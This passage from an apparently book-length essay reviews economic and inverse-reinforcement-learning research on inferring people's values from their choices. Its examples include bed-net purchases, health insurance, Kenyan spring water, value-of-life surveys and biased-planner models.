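Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, built measured beliefs into a full model. They used data on 566 households from the bed-net trial by Tarozzi and colleagues, all in villages where a lender sold insecticide-treated nets on credit. The nets needed fresh insecticide every six months. Households could buy a net alone and pay 15 or 18 rupees for each re-treatment, or choose a contract that included two re-treatments in the loan. Half the households bought nets, and they divided almost equally between the two contracts. After six months,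 owners re-treated 92% of the nets with re-treatment included in the loan, but 36% of the others.

Most people thought nets worked. When asked to show the chance of malaria by holding up fingers, about three-quarters indicated that an adult without a net was certain to catch it within a year, or that a treated net removed the risk. They expected a working man's episode of malaria to cost about 2,900 rupees, at a time when a farm laborer earned about 50 rupees a day. It is therefore puzzling that half the households refused nets.

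The model allows three types of people: consistent people, and the naive and sophisticated present-biased people from the gym example. A present-bias factor multiplies the value of everything in the future, so a factor of 0.5 halves the weight of any later benefit. The model also applies an ordinary discount factor for each six months. Mahajan and colleagues assume that beliefs about malaria affect a choice only through its expected future consequences. Suppose one household thinks a net removes the risk of malaria and another, alike in other ways, thinks it halves the risk. If both would certainly get malaria without a net, and malaria costs 2,000 rupees, the first household expects the net to save it 1,000 rupees more than the second does. The researchers can infer how heavily the first household weighs the future from how much more likely it is to buy or re-treat a net.

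This gives only the product of the present-bias factor and the ordinary discount factor. To separate them, the model uses the first decision, when both re-treatments are still in the future. Present bias then reduces the value of both by the same proportion, so only the ordinary discount factor affects how they compare. A sophisticated buyer plans around this bias. A naive buyer's plans are harder to interpret, so the estimates assume that all three types have the same ordinary discount factor.

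An estimated 36% of households were consistent, 48% naive and 16% sophisticated. The ordinary discount factor was almost 1, but the present-bias factor was 0.06 for naive people and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. In simulations, present bias added about 812 rupees to the median household's malaria costs over the study using people's own beliefs about nets, or 488 rupees using results from medical trials. A net cost about 200 rupees, but a naive buyer who values the 812 rupees at 6% of their full amount sees only 47 rupees of benefit.

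These factors are surprisingly low. Mahajan and colleagues cite estimates of 0.83 to 0.90 from experiments with effort, 0.55 from gym contracts and about 0.37 from a health program in rural Punjab. One reason to doubt the low factors is that the model has no borrowing limit and treats a rupee as equally valuable in good and bad times, so a household that skipped re-treatment because it had no cash that day would count as present-biased. Lack of cash is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the fee was about a third of a day's wage and households had a year to pay for the nets themselves, but the model doesn't allow for it even as a partial explanation.

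The evidence on types is also thin. To distinguish them, the researchers asked people to choose between money now and money later, and looked for the reversals that suggest present bias. An estimated 35% of people who reversed their choices were consistent types, compared with 36% of those who didn't. This difference met the formal condition for identification but barely helped tell the types apart, so separating them depends heavily on the model's other assumptions.

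### Caution and confusion about health insurance

The estimate of present bias in Odisha may have included the effect of a constraint missing from the model. *Health Insurance for "Humans"* (Handel and Kolstad, 2015) studies insurance choices in which missing information made people look more risk-averse than they were. Employees of a large American firm could choose between a plan with broad coverage and a cheaper one under which they paid more of their own medical bills. Both gave access to the same doctors and treatments. Many people chose the broad plan although they could expect to save a good deal with the other one, which looks like a strong dislike of risk.

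The researchers surveyed 4,500 employees soon after they chose a health plan, and linked the answers to each person's choices and medical claims. About 20% wrongly thought the broad plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. People also expected the cheaper plan to involve more paperwork and time. The researchers included these answers in the model, along with risk aversion and the distribution of each person's likely medical costs.

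In the working-paper version, Handel and Kolstad (2013) express the results in terms of a coin toss that pays 1,000 dollars on heads. The estimates give the loss on tails that would leave the average person indifferent between playing and not playing. Someone who didn't mind risk would accept a loss of up to 1,000 dollars.

| What the model includes | Acceptable loss on tails |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion and health risk | 367 dollars |
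| Also the tendency to keep last year's plan | 812 dollars |
| Also poor information and expected hassle | 913 dollars |

Most of the apparent caution disappears once the model allows for inertia, people's tendency to stay in their old plan, which the researchers could measure without a survey by comparing new employees with existing ones. Accounting for information explains less of the caution, but it matters for policy. If the firm removes the broad plan, as it later did, the model with information and hassle estimates an average harm from extra risk of 62 dollars a person, compared with 148 dollars in the model with inertia alone and 511 dollars in the simplest model.

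Those figures assume that a mistaken belief about doctors stops mattering once everyone is in the same plan. That seems right for access to doctors, because the belief was false. It is less clear for paperwork, which may be a real nuisance, so Handel and Kolstad try several assumptions about it. They also did not assign information at random, and people may have known less about the cheaper plan because they had already decided against it. They examined this possibility, but telling a random group of employees that the doctors were the same would have been a stronger test. They also warn that the direction of the result depends on the setting. If people had overrated the cheaper plan, leaving out their mistakes would have made them seem more willing to take risks than they were.

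### Cows, casual work and village credit

A woman who does casual farm work and keeps no animals may prefer that work, may be bad with livestock, or may be unable to afford a cow. In *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022) try to distinguish these explanations in rural Bangladesh. They followed 6,000 very poor households over 11 years spanning a program that gave cows to a randomly chosen group.

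Their model of work, set out in *Online Appendix for Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2021), has a separate term for each explanation. A household chooses its hours with livestock, l, its hours of paid work, h, and the hours of help it hires, h′, to maximize

A f(k) g(l + h′) + wh − w′h′ − ½(√ψₗ l + √ψₕ h)².

The first term is income from livestock, which depends on ability A, capital k and total hours of labor. The next two are wages earned and wages paid. The last is the unpleasantness of work, where ψₗ and ψₕ measure how much the household dislikes each kind. The household also faces limits on how much paid work it can find, how much help it can hire, and how many hours it can work in total. If a household with no cow earns nothing from livestock, it will choose l = 0 whatever its ability or tastes, so we can't infer either from its occupation. Giving it a cow changes k but not A or the ψs.

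Balboni and colleagues found a threshold in initial assets. Households above it accumulated more and moved from casual labor into running small livestock businesses, while those below it slid back into poverty. Inclination alone wouldn't produce this threshold, because households that didn't care for livestock would have returned to casual labor whatever they owned. The estimated model implies that almost all the program's beneficiaries had been in the wrong kind of work for their abilities and tastes, and that the gains from correcting this would far exceed the program's cost.

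The threshold is good evidence that assets matter, though not quite as good as a second experiment would be. Cows were assigned at random, but households' existing assets were not, and those just above the threshold may have been more able or more interested in livestock to begin with. The claim that people were doing the wrong kind of work also relies on the model, because it compares the hours they actually worked with the hours they would have chosen if they had owned more.

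Kaboski and Townsend's *A Structural Evaluation of a Large-Scale Quasi-Experimental Microfinance Initiative* (2011) applies the same approach to credit. The Thai government gave each village an equal sum to lend, so households in small villages gained more credit than those in large ones. The model includes uncertain income, limits on borrowing, and investments that a household must make in full or not at all. Kaboski and Townsend estimated it from data collected before the program, and it correctly predicted that consumption would rise by more than borrowing. This makes sense if households had been short of credit, because people who can borrow in an emergency need less savings. A researcher who saw only the rise in spending might have concluded that the villagers were impatient. Some households valued the program far above its cost per household, but the total benefit was less than the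 total cost.

### How much the equations decide

Critics of structural estimation object that results often come from the assumed equations when readers think they come from the data. The filter experiment is open to this objection. Suppose households also like the look of the filter, which adds 1 to everyone's log odds. Then λ = 0.4 without a loan and λ = 0.2 with one fit all four groups perfectly, and θ is still 5. But a working filter is now worth 25 dollars to a household with a loan, rather than the 50 dollars the researchers estimated by assuming that looks didn't matter.

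In the bed-net study, such choices greatly affect the estimates. When the model included three types of people and differences in their tastes, the ordinary discount factor was almost 1, so people barely discounted the next six months apart from their present bias. When Mahajan and colleagues removed the differences in taste, it fell to 0.03. With a single consistent type it was 0.01, which would mean that people hardly cared about the next six months. They also simulated data with three types and fitted the one-type model to it, and the estimated discount factor was again too low. This supports their preferred version, but all the models they compared leave out borrowing limits.

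More flexible equations help only partly. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to estimate some quantities, with valid confidence intervals, without assuming a particular form for the reward. They use the logarithm of each action's observed probability in place of the reward. For the cartridge household, this correctly shows that always paying is worth about 14 dollars more than never paying, in total over the whole future, but it doesn't reveal the value of clean water. To find the reward itself, the observer still has to fix its average level in each state, for example with an anchor action. The method also still assumes the logit formula and a known discount factor.

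A better response is to collect data that include the missing variation. In the filter experiment, the researchers could set prices at random. Among doubting households with a loan, cutting the price to 5 dollars would raise purchases from 50% to 62% if looks didn't matter, and to 73% if they did, so the researchers would no longer have to rely on the equation to tell which was true. Rawat and Rust call the chance to run such experiments a luxury. It usually is for past choices, but a lender or a website that sets its own terms can often vary them at little expense.

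Randomization doesn't guarantee that an offer changes only one thing. Households might take a loan for a filter as a sign that the lender trusts the product. If the offer raised the doubters' belief from 0.2 to 0.4 and left the others at 0.8, the demonstration would add only 2 to the log odds among households with a loan, and the spare observation would reveal the problem. If the offer raised everyone's belief by 0.1, the demonstration would still add 3, and the test would not detect the problem. The researchers would then underestimate λ by 0.05. Asking about beliefs again after the loan offer would reveal the change in both cases.

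The bed-net data came from a randomized trial, but the model used only villages where every client got the same offer, so the randomization did not help separate the effects of beliefs, cash and present bias. A new trial could give some households information about how well nets work, and others a small cash grant just before the re-treatment visit. If a lack of cash had stopped people from re-treating their nets, the grant should lead many more to do so. Strongly present-biased households would mostly spend the grant on something else.

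## Comparing rich and poor, and values changed by hardship

Cheap credit would let a poor household pay for clean water out of next year's income, but that income would still be small. Willingness to pay therefore depends on wealth even among people who can borrow freely, have insurance, know the facts and attend to them. Long hardship may also change what people want. If it does, removing the hardship will not immediately show what they would have wanted without it.

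### The same gain at two incomes

Suppose a person's utility is the natural logarithm of yearly consumption, c, and a year of clean water adds 0.01 to their utility. The most they would pay for the water is the x that solves ln(c − x) + 0.01 = ln c, about 1% of c. Someone who consumes 1,000 dollars a year would pay about 10 dollars, and someone who consumes 50,000 would pay about 500. Both gain the same wellbeing, but the richer person would pay 50 times as much. If σ, the measure of risk aversion, is 2 instead of 1, the ratio is 50², or 2,500.

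An analyst can divide by these factors to turn dollars back into wellbeing, but this assumes that both people get the same wellbeing from the same consumption. Their choices can't confirm that, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes nothing that person does. Comparisons between rich and poor therefore need a moral or psychological assumption, however good the data on each person's choices.

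### Walking for clean water in Kenya

In *Spring Cleaning*, Kremer, Leino and colleagues (2011) used how far rural Kenyan households walked for clean water to estimate what they would give up for it. A charity was sealing natural springs in concrete, in random order, so that the water flowed from a pipe instead of seeping out where people and animals could contaminate it. This protection cut fecal contamination at the spring by 66% and diarrhea among young children by about a quarter.

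The water was free, and most households could choose between several sources, so getting cleaner water could mean walking farther but not spending money. In the simplest version of the model, protection adds 0.51 to the log odds of choosing a spring, and each extra minute of round-trip walking subtracts about 0.145, after a correction for misreported distances. Protection was therefore worth about three and a half minutes of walking per trip. A fuller model, which lets tastes differ between households, puts its average value at 32.4 eight-hour workdays a year. The researchers then used this estimate to infer how much households valued a child's life.

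1. Protection prevented about 3.2 cases of child diarrhea per household each year, so households gave up about 10 work days per case.
2. If protection reduces deaths in the same proportion as cases, it prevents a little over one death per 1,000 cases. That makes about 8,700 work days per death, or 35 years of work.
3. Households' answers to survey questions put the value of a work day spent fetching water at 8.8 cents. The value of preventing a child's death is then 769 dollars.

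Kremer and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because households may also like protected springs for other reasons, such as easier water collection. American estimates of the value of a life usually run from 2 to 7 million dollars.

Thirty-five years of work is a great deal to give up, so we shouldn't conclude that these parents cared little whether their children lived. The dollar figure is small because it values their time at 8.8 cents, only about 7% of the local farm wage. That value came from asking 104 people how much they would pay, and how far they would walk, for a protected spring. People short of cash will offer little money and many minutes, which makes the dollar value of their time look low. Measuring value in walking time avoids this problem, but converting the minutes to dollars brings it back.

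| Value of a work day | Preventing a child's death | Saving a year of healthy life |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 cents (from the survey answers) | 769 dollars | 24 dollars |
| A quarter of the local wage | 2,715 dollars | 84 dollars |
| The full local wage | about 11,000 dollars | about 340 dollars |

Health planners in poor countries often approve programs that save a year of healthy life for $100 to $150. The households' valuation is below that range in the first two rows and above it in the third. The full wage is probably too high, since farm work is seasonal and often far away, but the comparison with planners depends heavily on this number.

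The calculation also assumes that households knew what protection did for their children. J-PAL concludes that people either do not understand that dirty water causes diarrhea, which it considers unlikely, or value child health less than experts assume. A third possibility is that parents know dirty water causes diarrhea but not how much of it a particular spring would prevent. A child might fall ill four times a year instead of five, which is hard to notice, and deaths are rarer still. Households with more children under three were no more willing to walk to a protected spring, although young children benefited most. An extra year of experience with protection made no difference either, but a year may be too short to learn from.

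Poverty alone could also produce a figure this low. Kremer and colleagues apply a model by Hall and Jones in which the dollar value of a year of life grows roughly with the square of consumption, as it would if σ were 2. Starting from the dollar value of a life in the United States, the model predicts a value between 477 and 1,603 dollars in an area as poor as this one. So these parents could have made the same choices even if they cared about their children as much as American parents do.

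### Asking people to weigh lives against money

Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, directly asked 1,820 poor people in Kenya and Ghana how much they would pay to reduce a risk of death. Interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine or vaccine that would lower this risk by 5 in 1,000. They let people spread their hypothetical payments over the ten years to reduce the effect of cash shortages. Respondents offered an average of $393 to protect themselves, which, divided by 0.005, gives about $79,000 per life. For children under five, they offered $465, or about $93,000 per life.

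This is about 120 times the figure from the Kenyan springs. The survey adjusts its dollars for local prices and the spring study does not, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

The survey's main advantage is that it told people the size of the risk. Revealed-preference studies usually assume that people already know it, and the economist Sindy Li, who worked on the survey, points out that researchers often can't check this. But nobody in the survey had to pay, and because the value of a life is estimated by dividing each offer by 0.005, every dollar of exaggeration adds 200 dollars to the estimate. Only 63% of respondents passed the checks on understanding small probabilities, and many could not tell 10 in 1,000 from 10 in 10,000. People who first heard about a medicine twice as effective offered more for it, but not twice as much, so the estimated value of a life depends on which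 medicine the interviewer describes.

The researchers therefore also asked respondents to choose between programs for their community, one that would save more children and one that would give more families 1,000 dollars each. This removes the respondent's own budget from the question and replaces tiny risks with numbers of people. On average, respondents valued saving one child under five as much as about 91 of these transfers, though with a wide margin of error.

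That average has a serious problem. The statistical model behind the figure of 91 assumes that enough cash would persuade anyone, but about 38% of respondents chose to save lives in every question. Some of the offers reached 10 million dollars, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025). GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had commissioned the survey to help it choose between health programs and cash. Some of these respondents doubted that the cash would reach people or that they would use it well, and such doubts don't show how much the respondents value a life. Others may have rejected the trade itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can hold values with no common scale, and that a utility function cannot represent such values.

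IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes 2025 trials of new questioning methods in Kenya and India. IDinsight gave respondents more time to think, asked them to explain the task back, and tried methods that reward honest answers. The answers were no more consistent than before, and about a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would change their minds.

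In Kenya, asking people about the springs also gave higher values than watching them walk there. Households' rankings of water sources implied a value almost twice as high as their trips did. When interviewers asked how much they would pay per year, the average answer was 17.64 dollars, six times the 2.96 dollars implied by walking. Answers also depended on the first amount mentioned, averaging about 24 dollars among people who first heard 500 shillings and 13 among those who first heard 250.

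The spring study is better evidence of what households will do, and the surveys are better evidence of how they rank outcomes explained to them. Neither gives a reliable dollar value for a child's life. A useful next experiment would tell randomly chosen households how many illnesses and deaths a protected spring prevents, then measure how far they walk to one. If they walked much farther than households that weren't told, the low value in the original study would partly reflect what people had believed about the health benefits.

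### Savings accounts and patience

Poor people could have the same values as rich people but face different circumstances, or hardship might also change their values. Carvalho, Prina and Sydnor (2015), in *The Effect of Saving on Risk Attitudes and Intertemporal Choices*, tested a version of this second idea with 1,236 women in slums around Pokhara, Nepal. A bank offered savings accounts to about half of them, chosen by lottery. A year later, 82% of the women offered an account had one, and the typical balance was more than a third of a week's household income.

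The researchers then asked the women to choose between coin tosses, which ranged from a certain 20 rupees to an even chance of 55 or nothing. About 14% of the women without the offer took the certain amount, compared with 10% of those with it. In a hypothetical question, women with the offer were also about 5 percentage points more likely to say they would wait a month for 330 rupees instead of taking 300. They also tended to be more patient when real money was at stake, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers estimated the women's underlying preferences, those with the offer had 5 to 7% lower risk aversion and a yearly discount rate 2 percentage points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

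Having savings might have changed the women's preferences, or it might just have made a loss or a delay easier to bear. Carvalho, Prina and Sydnor lean cautiously toward a change in preferences, partly because household spending was about the same in both groups. Also, as the expensive national festival of Dashain approached, families cut back on chicken to prepare for it, but the women did not become less willing to wait. This suggests that they judged the experimental choices separately from their finances. In Mali, however, answers to similar questions did change with people's finances. The women in Nepal also still had their savings when the researchers tested them. Testing them again after they had spent the money would be more informative, because a change in preferences should remain after the savings are gone.

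Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), followed people over time instead. In both 2007 and 2008, they offered low-income taxpayers in Boston 22 choices between 50 dollars later and a smaller amount sooner. Average answers were nearly identical in the two years' samples. Only 203 people gave usable answers in both years. They made the same choice 73% of the time, but their discount factors were only weakly correlated from one year to the next (0.25).

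Changes in income explained little about who changed their answers, even though 27% of the group had gained at least 30% in income and 17% had lost at least that much. This is evidence against the idea that an ordinary bad year makes people impatient. It is weaker evidence about prolonged poverty, since nearly everyone in the study had a low income, and those who returned were older and better off than those who did not. Values could also form much earlier in life, which a one-year study would miss. *Constructive Alignment* cites surveys across many countries that link differences in values between generations to how economically secure people were when they were young, though such surveys cannot easily separate the effect of security from that of everything else that changed between generations.

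### Does scarcity impair thinking?

Alternatively, poverty may leave people's values unchanged but make them harder to act on. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues argued that money worries use up mental capacity. Poor shoppers in New Jersey did worse on reasoning tests after thinking about an expensive car repair than after thinking about a cheap one, while richer shoppers did equally well in both cases. Indian sugarcane farmers did worse before the harvest, when money was short, than afterward.

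Later evidence is mixed. Wicherts and Scholten reanalyzed the shopping-mall data without dividing people into rich and poor, and the result disappeared. The payday experiment described earlier found no difference in thinking before and after Americans were paid. A large replication project in 2018 could not reproduce a related finding, that playing a game with few turns leaves people mentally tired. When the original researchers then repeated their own experiments, they could not reproduce the tiredness result either, but they did confirm that players with few turns borrow too many from later rounds. In 2021, O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies from the wider literature, and some clearly succeeded while others clearly failed. Many of those studies only prompted people to think about scarcity, which only roughly approximates being poor.

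The best recent evidence that scarcity makes people think badly is *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, in which Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues paid some Indian factory workers part of their wages early. Those workers' output rose by about 7% and they made fewer careless mistakes, with the largest effects among the poorest. Financial strain therefore probably affects concentration in some settings, but the broad claim about scarcity is not well established. Even if it were, it would be a reason to expect more mistakes in poor people's choices, not to conclude that they value different things.

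### Wants that adapt to what is possible

Philosophers have also worried that hardship can change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called a preference *adaptive* if someone stops wanting a thing because it is out of reach, without noticing why. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from trying something and learning that one dislikes it.

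Amartya Sen argued that adaptation makes satisfaction a poor measure of how well deprived people are doing. He cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government program encouraged them to discuss their situation, after which they demanded clean water. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain basic capabilities, such as being able to be healthy, whether or not people ask for them, and then leave people free to decide whether to use them.

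The women's values may not have changed, though. They may always have cared about health and only then learned that the water was harming it, or that complaining could work.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against the related mistake of treating poor women's stated wants as symptoms of oppression. A woman who gives her husband the best food may think she deserves less. Or she may depend on his wage and goodwill, and have decided that keeping both is worth a worse meal. In the second case, her values are intact but her options are bad. Telling her that she deserves better would not help, but an income of her own might. Khader allows that some wants do conflict with a person's basic wellbeing and would change in better conditions. But she thinks outsiders who suspect this should examine the suspicion with the person rather than overrule her.

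### Which wants count as a person's values

After making all these corrections, an observer still has to decide which wants to act on. The simplest option is the wants people actually have. People know their own lives, and following their choices keeps an official or an AI system from substituting its own. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* makes a similar case for letting the views of poor people guide charitable spending. But actual wants can rest on mistakes, and the doubting household in the filter example probably would not want an observer to defer to its false belief.

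A second answer is what people would want if their beliefs were true. The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of this, in which a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This suits the filter case, because the household wants the filter only as a means to clean water. It works less well when learning the facts would change the person. Nobody knows what a farmer would want after fully understanding city life, and that understanding might change the farmer so much that the new wants would be a poor guide for the farmer as they are now. The observer also has to decide which beliefs are false. Telling people the facts and letting them choose, as Jensen did with the schoolboys, is safer than acting on a guess about what they would choose.

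The third answer is what people would want without their constraints. This is right for the cash-short household. But removing every constraint would make the household rich, and a rich household's wants are a bad guide to helping a poor one. The person who consumes 1,000 dollars a year gains 0.01 in utility from clean water, while 200 dollars in cash would raise their utility by ln 1.2, or about 0.18, which is 18 times as much. But with 50,000 dollars a year, they would pay 500 dollars for the water, so a donor guided by that figure might spend the 200 dollars on clean water instead of giving cash. It makes more sense to imagine the person with fair credit and insurance, but with their actual wealth.

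Both corrected answers can be called paternalistic, since someone else decides what a person would want. Kremer and colleagues apply the term to a planner who values a year of healthy life at 125 dollars, several times the value implied by the households' walking. They say such a planner might be right because families may underestimate the benefits, put off worthwhile efforts, or ignore the illnesses their children pass to others. Families may also give children less weight in their decisions than they should. The planner's figure is equivalent to about 4,100 dollars for preventing a child's death, far less than the values poor Kenyans and Ghanaians gave in the surveys. So a planner who overrides the values implied by people's behavior can come closer to the values they state.

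The charge is much weaker when the planner offers something that people can refuse. A loan, accurate information or a free trial lets people act on a corrected want if they have one, and otherwise leaves them as they were. A trial can also help with adapted wants. A family that has never had clean water could use a filter for a few months, then choose to keep it or take its price in cash. If the family keeps the filter, the planner cannot tell from that choice alone whether the family discovered an old want or acquired a new one.

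## Learning values from observed actions

A planner who lends a family a filter can talk to them afterward, but inverse reinforcement learning usually has only a record of what somebody did, a description of the surroundings, and an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the usual assumptions: people choose optimally, follow the Boltzmann model, or maximize causal entropy (the machine-learning derivation of the logit formula). Real people do none of these things exactly, so all three models are misspecified.

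One response is to treat beliefs, biases and constraints as unknowns and estimate them along with the reward. In the filter example, a learner that considered only the price and the household's value favored a value of 8 dollars over 50 by more than 28,000 to one after three refusals. Suppose the learner also considers a household that values a working filter at 50 dollars but believes it has a 0.1 chance of working. That household refuses about 62% of the time, compared with 55% for the low-value household, so three refusals favor doubt over low value by about three to two. The learner is no longer falsely certain that the value is low, but it still can't tell whether the household doubts the filter or places little value on it.

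### Two donut shops and a vegetarian cafe

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built an early learner of this kind for *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (conference version, 2016). They represented the observed person as a short computer program with three parts.

1. The person follows the Boltzmann model, with α in place of β.
2. The person may discount hyperbolically, giving a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), and may be naive or sophisticated about it, as in the gym example.
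3. The person has a probability for each thing they can't see, such as whether a shop is open, and updates it by Bayes' rule on getting closer.

The model then describes a person with five unknowns: the utilities, the starting beliefs, the type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting), k and α. The learner calculates how likely each combination on a grid of values was to produce the observed path. It then multiplies that likelihood by the combination's prior probability to get its relative probability after the observation.

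In the main scenario, Alice walks through a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. She takes the shortest path to the cafe but goes into the second donut branch, which is on the way. Her route fits neither a plan to get a donut all along, since the first branch was closer, nor a plan to eat at the cafe, since she stopped before reaching it.

Here is how a naive Alice could do this, using invented numbers. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to her, the cafe is worth v, and k is 1. The nearer branch is 3 steps away and the cafe is 6 steps away. At the start, the discounted value of a donut is 6/4, or 1.5, and that of the cafe is v/7, so she heads for the cafe only if v is above 10.5. At the door of the second branch, the discounted value of a donut is 6 and that of the cafe, two steps farther on, is v/3, so she goes in for a donut only if v is below 18. A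 naive Alice who does both therefore likes the cafe between 1.75 and 3 times as much as the donut.

Alice may also have been unaware that the nearer branch was open, or she may prefer the donuts at the other one. Without earlier trips to learn from, the learner rated both explanations above naive planning, because naive planning explains the path only for a narrow range of utilities. When 31 people explained the path in their own words, their three leading explanations matched the learner's.

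Estimating everything jointly also captures how the unknowns depend on each other. Another character, Beth, takes a long way round to the cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. She probably likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence either way. A learner that first settled on a single estimate of her belief would lose this connection.

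In a third test, one character ate donuts on two trips and at the cafe on one. A learner that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The full learner put the probability that the character preferred the cafe at 0.59, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. This is weak support because the margin of error on the judges' figure was 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. The judges are also an odd standard, since Alice and Beth are fictional and nobody can check what they really wanted. The judges could be making the same mistake as the program. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman named finding another standard as a priority for later work.

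### A mistaken idea of how things work

Alice could be wrong about whether a shop is open. People can also be wrong about what their actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) set out to infer such mistakes from behavior.

Suppose a household puts a purifying tablet in its water and drinks after five minutes, but the tablet needs thirty minutes to work. A learner that uses the true transitions has to infer that the household buys tablets that do nothing because it enjoys the taste or the ritual. A learner that estimates the transitions the household believes in can infer, more sensibly, that the household wants clean water and thinks five minutes is enough. Both explanations predict what the household will do tomorrow, but only the second gives an assistant a reason to mention the thirty minutes.

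Since the behavior is the same either way, the learner needs to know the goal in at least some cases. If a clinic pays the household for every jar of water that tests clean, and the household still waits only five minutes, the short wait almost certainly reflects a belief. The learner can then infer that the household holds the same belief about the water it drinks at home. The tennis study used the same logic when it assumed that players serve to win.

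Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Mu and colleagues traced poor choices in laboratory experiments to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on how to tell whether a bad choice comes from wrong beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action.

### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible biases in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead tried to learn the planner, the process that turns a reward into behavior. Any reward can fit any behavior if the planner can be anything, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still allows a planner that minimizes a reversed reward, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person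 is close to optimal.

Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns actions. When the rewards for 7,000 tasks were known, they trained the network on those tasks until it reproduced the person's behavior. They then froze the network and, for 1,000 new tasks, adjusted the rewards until its actions matched the person's. Without known rewards, they first trained the network to copy an optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

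The simulated people were optimal, short-sighted, naive, sophisticated, overconfident or underconfident, each type with and without random errors. The score is the share of the available reward that an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

| How the learner models the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choices | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7% |
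| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns both together from scratch | 2.6% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of neural-network planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. When the simulated person acted optimally, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. But their full results are more favorable to learning. Averaged over all the simulated people, the exact algorithm scored only 71.9%, because it did very badly on some who made random errors. An exact algorithm that allowed for the right amount of error might have beaten both.

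The same results show that predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a learner has inferred a person's values. When the person acted optimally, the learner that started from scratch predicted 72.4% of actions on new maps, more than any other, but its inferred reward was the worst and nearly worthless. The exact algorithm predicted only 25.7%, although its inferred reward was almost perfect. Accurate prediction was difficult because several actions were often equally good.

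### Fixing the goal and learning the mistakes

In some jobs, an outsider can say what the goal ought to be. For these cases, *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets a researcher specify the reward and infer how a person falls short of it.

In one simulation, doctors could order tests before making a diagnosis. Half the patients were ill, and each test cost 1 point and was right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 36. Two positive tests make illness 84% likely, and three make it 93% likely. An unbiased doctor waited for a third positive test. One biased doctor stopped after two because they overestimated how much the tests revealed. Another interpreted the tests correctly but required too little evidence.

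Ordinary reward learning could not distinguish the two doctors. It estimated that they weighed a wrong diagnosis 2.7 and 2.6 times as heavily as a right one, when the true figure was 3.6, so both looked careless. With the reward fixed at its true value, the new method identified each doctor's bias. The difference would matter to a hospital because better information about the tests would help only the first doctor.

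Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study. They estimated that doctors were less prone to overrate the evidence when the patient was a woman or over 75. But here the researchers had to choose the reward themselves. If doctors cared more about being certain with older patients, the method would wrongly attribute that difference in values to a difference in beliefs. The researchers present their estimates as an "as-if" description of behavior, which seems appropriately cautious.

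### When a limit looks like a dislike

Steinhardt and Evans point out in a 2017 essay that an observer who wrongly thinks a person can do something may infer that the person places a high value on not doing it. For example, an observer who didn't know the household was short of cash might conclude that it had a strong aversion to filters.

Scobee and Sastry (2020) and Malik and colleagues (2021) developed methods for inferring constraints directly. As Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues describe the task in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the learner starts with a model of the world and its rewards that has no constraints, then looks for the set of constraints that best explains what people did. If everyone walks around a field when the straight path is shorter, the learner adds a rule against crossing the field. Both earlier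 methods add constraints greedily, taking whichever one helps most at each stage, and assume that each action always has the same result in a given situation. Glazier and colleagues allow for uncertain results and replace absolute limits with penalties. In their test grid, each step carries a penalty of 4, breaking a constraint carries a penalty of 50, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10.

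A large penalty and an absolute limit can be almost impossible to distinguish. Suppose crossing the field saves a walker 4 units of effort but brings a penalty of 10. Under the Boltzmann model, the log odds of crossing are 4 − 10, or −6, so the walker crosses about once in 400 trips. An observer who watched 100 trips would have a 78% chance of seeing no crossings. A walker blocked by a high wall would never cross, so 100 trips without a crossing hardly favor either explanation.

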